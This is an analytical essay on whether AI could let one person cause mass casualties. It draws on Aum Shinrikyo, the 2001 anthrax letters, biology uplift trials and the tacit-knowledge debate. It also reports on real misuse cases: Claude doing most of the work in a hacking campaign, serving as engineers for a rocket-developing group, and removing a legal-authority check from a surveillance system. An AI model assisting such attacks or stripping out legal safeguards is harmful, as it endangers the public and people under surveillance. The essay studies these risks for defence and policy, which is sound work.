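Danzig studied Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. Yuki, Hough and colleagues published the results in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that some of them were on death row at the time.

Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, had predicted an apocalypse since 1985 and came to believe that the cult should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

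Between 1990 and 1993, members of the cult repeatedly released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax. Their targets included the Japanese parliament, an airport and the areas around two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, the releases harmed no one. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

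Aum's money did not make up for its lack of skill. The head of the cult's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work on viruses, but lacked practical skill with bacteria. Bleek thinks that Aum probably never obtained a harmful strain, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had.

A plan with many steps can easily fail because every step has to succeed. If a project has five steps and an even chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. Making one step certain raises this only to about 6 per cent, but raising the chance at every step from 50 to 80 per cent raises it to about 33 per cent. A helper who is moderately useful at every step can therefore matter more than one who completely solves a single problem. In practice, the steps are not independent, and a group can try again, as Aum Shinrikyo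 did.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The attack was terrible, but far smaller than the apocalypse Asahara wanted.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group with so much money, staff and determination could not make a working biological weapon, the task must be harder than many people had claimed. Bleek agrees that people often exaggerate how easy it is, but he blames Aum's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that another group might be less inept. The cult is only one case, and a strange one, since its members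 also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space.

Aum is a difficult case for Kelly's argument about helpers. About a dozen members of its inner circle committed crimes themselves, and many ordinary members worked in the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. The first killings made it harder for the inner circle to leave, because they were already guilty of serious crimes. So a group can recruit for mass murder if it hides the purpose from most members and draws the rest in gradually.

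Even a clumsy biological programme in a residential neighbourhood can go unrecognised for years. In 1993, people living near one of Aum Shinrikyo's buildings complained about a foul smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack in 1995.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to three media offices and two American senators. The attacks killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the US Justice Department (2010), which concluded after a huge investigation that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Aum had no one like Ivins, whom the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes as a scientist at the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases.

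The case against Ivins never went to trial. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) reports that he killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing to file charges. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that an independent committee could not reach a definite conclusion about the anthrax's source from the scientific evidence alone. The committee did not clear Ivins, since investigators also relied on other evidence.

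If the official finding is right, one trained person with access to a good laboratory did what a cult with thousands of members and millions of dollars could not. Joy's remark that we are lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist then seems less fanciful. The skill barrier stops most people who want to kill, but not someone who already has the skill. Protection against such a person depends on employers noticing warning signs and on how rarely experts want to kill.

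The five deaths are probably a poor measure of what the sender could have done. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not normally spread from person to person, so neither case shows how much harm a lone attacker or a small group could do with a contagious disease, the subject of Bostrom's "bio-doom".

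### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI shares some features with nuclear weapons and others with biology, as the table shows.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Practical skill, and for some diseases the microbe itself | Advanced chips to train the strongest models |
| Cost of copying | High: every bomb needs more fissile material | Low in principle, because microbes multiply, but it takes skill | Almost nothing to copy a model, though running it takes computing power |
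| Visibility | High: large plants | Low: looks like ordinary laboratory work | High for the largest data centres, low for private use of a downloaded model |
| Does the harm spread by itself? | Fallout drifts, but does not multiply | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Only through something else, such as a computer virus |
| Possible defences | Guarding material, deterring states | Vaccines, treatment, clean air, early detection | Refusals and account bans on hosted models, safer software, defences against each kind of attack |
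| Civilian benefit | Electricity and medicine, but none from owning a bomb | Very large, in medicine and farming | Very large, in most kinds of work |

Alexander concluded in a Slate Star Codex essay that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should". The public loses almost nothing by being denied plutonium, because nobody needs it at home. An AI model that could help a murderer also helps nurses, students and programmers, and it may help the people who design vaccines. Restricting it could still be right, but the public would lose much more than the nuclear comparison suggests.

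Someone who steals an AI model, or downloads an open-weight one, can also make as many copies as they like, which a thief can't do with a nuclear bomb. Amodei expects the computers that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it afterwards, working separately or together. Someone who rents or steals only a small share of that computing power could still put many copies to work.

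Training the strongest AI models has something like a nuclear bottleneck, because it takes huge numbers of advanced chips in large data centres, which governments can find and regulate. But the chips can be reused to train other models, whereas a bomb uses up its fissile material, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Controlling chips can therefore limit who builds the next powerful model, but it does little to stop someone who already has a copy of the last one from using it.

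AI also differs from nuclear and biological weapons because it harms people indirectly, through software, machines or microbes, or by persuading someone to act. Anything that makes these hard to use as weapons still limits a person who has AI. A would-be nuclear terrorist with a brilliant AI adviser would still lack fissile material, so the nuclear barrier should hold for individuals as long as governments guard their stocks. Cyberattacks have no comparable barrier because the weapon is software. AI's effect on biological weapons depends largely on whether it can replace the practical skill that Aum lacked despite its money.

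## What AI adds for a person without skill or helpers

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and thousands of members, and its biological weapons still failed. Premise 2 is that AI could let one untrained person do better. AI can help such a person in several ways, and the evidence for each is different. Suppose someone with no technical background wants to open an online shop:

- An AI model could give information, by explaining how online shops work and which software to use.
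- It could troubleshoot. The owner describes what went wrong, the model suggests a fix, and they go back and forth until the page loads.
- It could do the work autonomously, writing and testing the software while the owner sleeps.
- It could replace people the owner would otherwise have to find and pay, such as a designer, a programmer and a bookkeeper.

AI probably changes least by supplying information, since search engines have done that for decades. Using AI in place of people matters most for Kelly's argument that a lone killer needs helpers, who may refuse. Experiments have mainly measured how AI helps with information and troubleshooting, mostly in biology. Evidence about AI working autonomously or replacing helpers comes largely from hacking.

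### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials use a design from medicine. Researchers recruit people with little experience of a task and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use AI and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and an assessor who doesn't know who had AI checks the results. Without a control group, researchers might credit AI with things that people could have learned from a video.

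Researchers test this with harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, and the cheapest of these tests take place entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not making full use of them.

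*Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. METR didn't take this as proof of uplift. Someone answering a written question is told that an experiment has failed and what the symptoms are, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything is wrong.

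### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest trial of novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The AI group had 77 people and the control group had 76.

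The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The main measure was how many people completed the three that together stand in for making a virus in a laboratory: keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no teacher or written instructions. They had to work out which materials to ask for from a list that included irrelevant ones.

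The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers about biology. The trial therefore tested how useful the models were, not how reliably they refused.

| | AI group | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median-style forecast from experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
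| Actually completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Kept cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells alive, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, one more person succeeded in the control group than in the AI group. The AI group had a higher success rate at keeping cells alive and succeeded about six days sooner. That difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

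Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these success rates would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. It would have detected a tripling about 73 per cent of the time.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made people worse. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but it gives little reason to think the models were no help.

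Between week 2 and week 8, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more heavily were no better at keeping cells alive.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

Some readers took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects the public. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, and the research institute RAND conducted the reanalysis together.

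It looked closely at a part of the DNA task that takes no manual skill. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. All the information they needed was on a screen, so a language model should be useful for this step.

In the AI group, 17 people failed with a plan that could have worked. The number appeared to be 44 in the original count, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the right ones and only 12 made the right product. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their final attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 made the right product and 17 did not.

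On the new count, up to 41 per cent of people with a workable plan succeeded at the bench, compared with 21 per cent on the old one. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice may also have been more careful at the bench.

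The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI can't make up for a lack of hands-on skill. Some failures that looked like clumsiness came from bad advice that beginners didn't know enough to question. Hands-on skill still mattered, since more than half the people with a workable plan failed.

Bad advice is also the easier problem for AI companies to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions much better than the older models had. Both improvements should help novices most, because an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask again. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but correct answers to last year's questions do not yet show that beginners would finish the work with a newer model's help.

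### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute the idea that attackers' inexperience protects the public. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. They put learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures at weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions at months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure at years.

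Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse doesn't require it. As evidence that basic laboratory skill is common, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things, and that some teenagers do gene editing at home.

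Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is the man who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 and had taught himself to build his bomb. But the example fits biology poorly, because growing bacteria takes the hands-on feel that Danzig described.

The Active Site trial is the sceptics' best reply. Students who learn laboratory skills usually have a teacher, classmates and a tested procedure. The novices in the trial had none of these. They had a working laboratory, free materials and eight weeks, but 144 of the 153 did not complete the core tasks. They also attempted the steps separately. A real attacker would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and make all the steps work together, without a researcher to confirm that each one had succeeded.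 It is also hard for outsiders to check the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills, because a full public defence of it would amount to directions.

But the same trial undermines a simple version of the sceptical view. Keeping cells alive depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells look healthy, which beginners traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues therefore expected it to be hard, yet more than half of the control group managed it with no mentor and no AI. Meanwhile, many of the novices who had AI failed at choosing pieces of DNA, which people can do entirely on paper.

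Whether a skill is easy to write down is therefore a poor guide to whether a beginner can learn it. It is more useful to ask, as Jia and colleagues do, how long each skill takes to learn. Needing weeks or months of practice will stop an impulsive person but gives much less protection against a patient one, although Aum had years and some scientific training and still failed.

### Anthropic's estimate and what it measures

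Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling in the chance of success dates from the same summer as the Active Site trial and seems to contradict it. He probably based it on a result from trials Anthropic published in May 2025, which is cited in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In those trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4, then the company's newest model, performed 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic responded by adding stronger protections to the model.

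These trials tested planning, and a plan that scores two and a half times as high is not necessarily two and a half times as likely to work. Even so, the two sets of results are compatible. A multiplier of 2.53 is just inside the range that Hong and colleagues considered plausible, and their trial had less than an even chance of detecting a doubling. A tripling is outside that range, at least for novices doing laboratory work.

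Amodei compares the help he has in mind to technical support talking a customer through a computer problem, except that it would last for weeks or months. In January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could take someone through the whole process of making a biological weapon. The person he describes has a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology. There are far more such people than virologists, but they are not representative of angry loners in general.

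Making people several times better at one task also doesn't necessarily make disasters more likely by the same factor. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and skilled forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a much stronger result, a fivefold uplift. The risk might rise less than the skill because an attacker faces other obstacles, and because trained people can cause outbreaks too, including by accident.

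### Help for people who already have training

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that novices are the wrong people to study. Its author thinks that AI will give experts a dangerous level of help before it does the same for novices, and that help to experts matters more for the worst outcomes. Hong and colleagues' account of their own result makes this plausible, since an expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer that a novice may follow for two weeks.

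The few biological cases that have become public also involve trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these cases, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

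Anthropic could not tell whether any of these researchers meant harm, because the same work can serve medicine. It treated the cases as evidence that states of concern were linked to serious research with peaceful and military uses. It said the cases did not show that an AI-assisted biological attack was imminent. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reports that the company found about 35 research efforts with potentially worrying features in 30 days of activity.

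Anthropic's tests suggested that its 2025 models could not yet give meaningful help with dangerous biological research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company says its current models are more capable, so it has tightened access to them.

None of the five cases is an example of premise 2, because the researchers had skills and probably colleagues and laboratories too. Yet more than 100 national security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology in 2026 named help for less skilled people and states as AI's chief threat. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 per cent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would increase it within two to three years. For novices, that increase is still a forecast. The laboratory evidence suggests modest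 help from models that are now more than a year old, and researchers have good reason to expect more from newer ones.

### Plotters with chatbots

People planning more ordinary violence already use AI. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning an attack on a school and alleged that AI had played a part in the planning. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (ICCT, 2026) opens with this case and analyses 12 violent plots in which chatbots played a supporting role. Its publisher, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, has identified at least 11 terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

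These cases show that violent people ask chatbots for help, but not how much the help matters, because there is no control group of similar plotters without AI. Someone who got an answer from a chatbot might have found it almost as quickly with a search engine. The number of cases will also rise as more people use chatbots, even if AI makes no plot more dangerous. When Amodei wrote in January 2026, he knew of attacks in which people had used language models, but none that involved biology.

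AI's clearest contribution to this kind of planning is speed. The US Government Accountability Office tested four popular chatbots in 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026) concludes that they supplied no new information but could assemble existing information into workable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. Many other models will answer too. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (CBS News, 2026) reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a safety test by the charity Tech Against Terrorism.

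A quick answer is no use to someone who can't carry it out. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that a faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich found that the group was very enthusiastic about AI. Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI "remains conventional".

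That fits a theory, cited by the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke, that violent extremists usually adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available in shops. A chatbot fits this description very well, unlike a biology laboratory. The most likely near-term result is therefore more competent versions of familiar attacks, such as those in the table of lone killers, rather than a sudden move to biological weapons. Such attacks would still kill people, but they would not by themselves raise the limit on the harm one person can do.

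### One person doing a team's work

Hacking gives premise 2 much stronger support, because software can do almost all of the work. In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. The activist also found an undocumented flaw in widely used website software and, with Claude's help, turned it into a working attack on at least four sites.

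Anthropic reports that AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions without waiting for instructions) did a large part of the work in most of the hacking operations it describes. AI agents also did nearly all of the work when criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one company and took data belonging to roughly 200 organisations it served. People still chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

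According to Anthropic, AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between individual hackers and operations with a state's resources, and campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is the judgement of the company's investigators, not the result of a trial. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and it sees only what people do with its own models. The hackers were not necessarily beginners, either. The French-speaking activist built several specialised tools and may have been a capable programmer before using AI.

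Still, reaching hundreds of organisations is a large increase in what a very small crew can do. For hacking, premise 2 already looks true about helpers and at least partly true about skill. The harm so far has been theft, extortion and exposure. Amodei thinks that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

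Autonomous work in biology is at an earlier stage. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier models could only explain how to use the software. In early projects, AI chooses the experiments and people do the physical work. GovAI treats automated laboratory work as something that may become possible later. If it does, the argument about tacit knowledge will change completely, because the user won't need hands-on laboratory skill.

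Testing a chatbot alone can underestimate the risk. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that don't show up when researchers test either one separately. The Forum is an industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, which took place a year before the paper. In that trial, people typed questions and did everything else themselves.

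### Accomplices made of software

Two other cases in Anthropic's report bear more directly on Kelly's question of whether a person can do without human helpers. In one, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks. Claude did most of the engineering, so one person completed work that would normally take a department.

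The consultant still needed a government, because programming alone can't give a private citizen access to every phone network in a country. The case is therefore a better example of the power to command than of the power to destroy. AI reduced the number of engineers a government needs to watch its own people. A human engineer might also have objected when the user asked to remove a step that required proof of legal authority before the system compiled a file on someone, but Claude removed it.

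The other case involves a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers, running several copies at once so that one wrote code, another did research and a third checked the code. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they ever had a working weapon. The group already had hardware and expertise, so AI filled some roles on an existing team rather than turning a beginner into a rocket engineer.

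Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni group's requests. The company later closed the accounts and passed information to governments and other organisations. Using a model that runs on a company's computers can therefore be almost as risky as involving a human accomplice, provided the company notices the misuse. Nobody monitors a model that runs on the user's own computer. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models and stayed in use after Anthropic banned the person who built it.

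## Who would use such power, and how many people it takes

Software that can replace human helpers adds to the danger only if somebody wants to use it for mass killing. Premise 3 is that among enough people, someone will want to. How soon a mass killing happens depends on how many people could carry one out, what share of them would ever try, and how often an attempt would work.

### One person in a million

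Bostrom bases premise 3 on the law of large numbers. He argues that if a randomly chosen person has even a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large population will almost certainly include people who do. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

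Bostrom offers no survey or crime statistics to support this figure. His nearest thing to evidence is a comparison with malicious hackers, who already disable city services for ransom and attack companies for a cause or out of curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear bomb than would break into a computer, so the comparison shows the variety of destructive motives but can't be used to estimate how common the worst ones are.

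Bostrom guesses that persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to give up would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Suppose the residual shrinks from 8,000 people to 4,000. If one attacker is enough to devastate civilisation, 4,000 are still far too many. The reduction prevents devastation only if more than 4,000 attackers are needed but no more than 8,000, which is a narrow part of the possible range.

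### Ability without motive, and motive without ability

Amodei suggests that the ability to kill on a huge scale and the desire to do so may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill but lack the training and self-control. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the biologist's ability.

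Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that institutions such as the police and the courts prevent severe harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unattractive. The threat of prison may deter the biologist, but it would not deter the apocalyptic residual, so society has to make the harm impossible for them. The paper also warns that greater destructive power would strengthen the incentive to attack.

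The evidence for a negative correlation between capability and the desire to kill is thin. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against it. Amodei answers that difficult attacks succeed only when the attacker is capable, so successful attackers will look capable even if most people who want to kill are not. That is reasonable, but it means researchers cannot tell from a list of successful attackers whether he is right. They would also need to know about people who wanted to attack but never managed to.

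Premise 3 can still hold if ability and motive are unrelated, though. If 30,000 people have the ability and one person in a million has the motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.03, so probably nobody has both. If AI raises the number of capable people to ten million, the expected number with both rises to ten.

The correlation affects what kind of help a loner would need. The biologist has both the knowledge and the patience to keep going for months when experiments fail. An AI model that explains every step supplies the knowledge, but the loner still has to keep doing the work unless machines can do that too.

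### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose *N* people are capable of an attack, each has a chance *p* of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a chance *s* of success. If they act independently, the chance of at least one success within *y* years is 1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*Ny*</sup>.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people are capable and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year. That gives an average of one attempt a year. If 10 per cent of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success within ten years is about 63 per cent.

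Now suppose only 30,000 experts are capable. Each is just as unlikely to try, but half of their attempts succeed. Together they make one attempt every 333 years on average, so the ten-year chance of a success is about 1.5 per cent. Each attempt is five times as likely to succeed, but there are more than 300 times fewer people who could make one.

The figure of 30,000 is less arbitrary than the others. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt says that at least that many people already have the laboratory skill to build a virus. They would still need to know which virus could cause a pandemic. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* warns that tens of thousands of skilled people may have access to that sort of information within a decade.

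The first example also assumes that the people who try are as competent as the rest of the group. The table shows that the result changes a great deal if they are the least able to finish a long task. All the chances of success are invented.

| Capable people | Yearly chance that each tries | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a success within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 experts | 1 in 10 million | 50% | 1.5% |
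| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% |
| 10 million, but those who try are a tenth as likely to succeed | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |
| 10 million, but those who try are a hundredth as likely to succeed | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 million, with a weaker motive | 1 in 80 million | 10% | 12% |

In the fourth row, ten million amateurs are slightly less dangerous than 30,000 experts. But an AI that helped those amateurs persevere could return the situation to the one in the second row, even if nobody's motives changed.

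The estimate of motive in the last row comes from a rough comparison with mass shootings. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out public shootings that killed at least four people in the United States between 1966 and 2019. That is about three attackers a year in a population that averaged roughly 260 million, or one person in 80 million per year. Shooting strangers takes little skill and guns are easy to get in the United States, so the rate depends mostly on how many people want to do it.

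By that standard, one in ten million looks high, especially since probably few of the gunmen wanted to kill millions. But the comparison leaves out people whom the police stopped and people who chose other methods. It also doesn't show how many people would attack if they could do far more damage.

Other writers have used similar arithmetic to estimate how long civilisation will last. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, assumed that a single use of some technology would end civilisation, so the model has only two inputs, the number of people who have the technology and the chance that each of them uses it in a given year. The median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by the product of those two numbers. As a stand-in for the number of capable people, Sotos counted authors with at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques over eight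 years, and found about 180,000.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts that number into the formula with a one-in-a-million yearly chance for each person, and gets a median of 3.8 years. If the attack also costs a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could pay for it, and the median rises to 251 years. Neither result is a forecast, and they differ by a factor of more than 60 because of one guess about whether the obstacle is knowledge or money. Someone who has written five papers on genetics can't necessarily make and spread a disease, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms.

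An average can also hide the one person who matters most. Sotos points out that someone might learn the skill in order to use it, and that person's chance of trying would be close to 100 per cent. In that case motive leads to ability, the opposite of the correlation Amodei describes.

### What "unstable" means

These arguments often describe the person as "unstable", which readers may take to mean mentally ill. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) combined 18 samples of terrorists and found that 17.4 per cent had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives. It estimated the figure for the general population at 29 per cent. These results do not support the idea that most terrorists are mentally ill. They also do not establish that terrorists are mentally healthier than other people, because the studies were weak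 and many relied on press and court reports that may omit a diagnosis.

Sarma and colleagues cite a European sample in which 25 per cent of lone attackers had been diagnosed with a mental illness. *Radicalisation in adolescents* cites a study in which 8 per cent of lone attackers had schizophrenia, a higher rate than among terrorists in groups or the general public.

Even so, a diagnosis is almost useless for identifying attackers. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, one million have schizophrenia and there are ten lone attackers a year. If 8 per cent of the attackers have schizophrenia, those one million people include fewer than one attacker a year on average. Police who watched all of them would still miss about nine of the ten attackers.

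Research on more common kinds of violence leads to a similar conclusion. *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour* reports that 9.4 per cent of people with a personality disorder had been violent, compared with 2.0 per cent of the general population. Even so, more than 90 per cent of those with a disorder had not been violent, and common violence, such as a fight outside a pub, is far less extreme than mass murder.

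"Unstable" is more accurate if it means "in a crisis". Of the 170 shooters in Peterson and colleagues' study, 121 were suicidal beforehand or intended to die in the attack. Psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) played some part in 51 cases. Only 46 had done a lot of planning, such as studying earlier shootings or visiting possible locations. The researchers treated missing information as a "no", so the true numbers may be higher. Wanting to die makes a person harder to deter but no better at carrying out a project that takes months.

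### Crisis, ideology, expertise and carelessness

People in crisis are probably the most common among those who might misuse a powerful tool, and often the least discreet. Nearly half of the mass shooters in Peterson and colleagues' study told someone beforehand that they meant to do harm. Those who had been suicidal or had previously had counselling were more likely to tell someone, which the researchers interpret as a cry for help. Those whose attack was related to psychosis were less likely to tell anyone. A long project would give a person in crisis more time to confide in somebody, and more time for the crisis to pass.

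An ideologue may be more patient. The FBI studied 52 lone terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015 (US Department of Justice). According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism*, 96 per cent of the attackers produced writing or videos for others to see, and in every case somebody had been worried about the attacker's behaviour. But someone else knew about the research or preparation in only a quarter of cases. The attackers were all men, but the FBI found no other common profile (UPI, 2019).

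Warning signs are easier to see after an attack. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) applied an 18-item checklist to the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 and found 72 per cent of the signs. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes a study in which most of the European lone attackers showed a similar share, typically including a personal grievance and a failed career. That study had no comparison group, and many people who never attack anyone have a grievance and a disappointing career. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone terrorists with the public and found that reports of a broken promise were much more common among the public, probably because journalists rarely mention such things about terrorists.

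*Terrorism and the internet* reports that in a British dataset, lone ideologues were 2.64 times as likely to learn online as terrorists in groups. AI could improve that instruction. But most ideologues want to protect or win over some group of people, and a contagious disease could kill that group too. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda are worrying exceptions. Al-Qaeda also tried to get biological and nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them.

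The number of people who want to kill everyone is very uncertain. Esvelt argues in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that such people are more common than one might think. Death tolls can understate what killers want. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 had planted bombs that could have killed hundreds of people in the cafeteria, but the bombs failed. This is some evidence that they wanted to kill many more people than they did, though hundreds of deaths are far from billions.

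A skilled insider needs the least help from AI. If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, as the official investigation found, he already had the training and laboratory he needed, just as Lubitz already had the aircraft. Lubitz was also in a crisis and had hidden from his employer that doctors had declared him unfit to work, so one person can fit more than one description. Amodei worries that AI would let experts like Ivins cause even more destruction. Insiders are few enough for employers to screen. Bostrom thinks that screening could reduce the danger in the first few years of a new technology, while only specialists can use it, and give society time to prepare.

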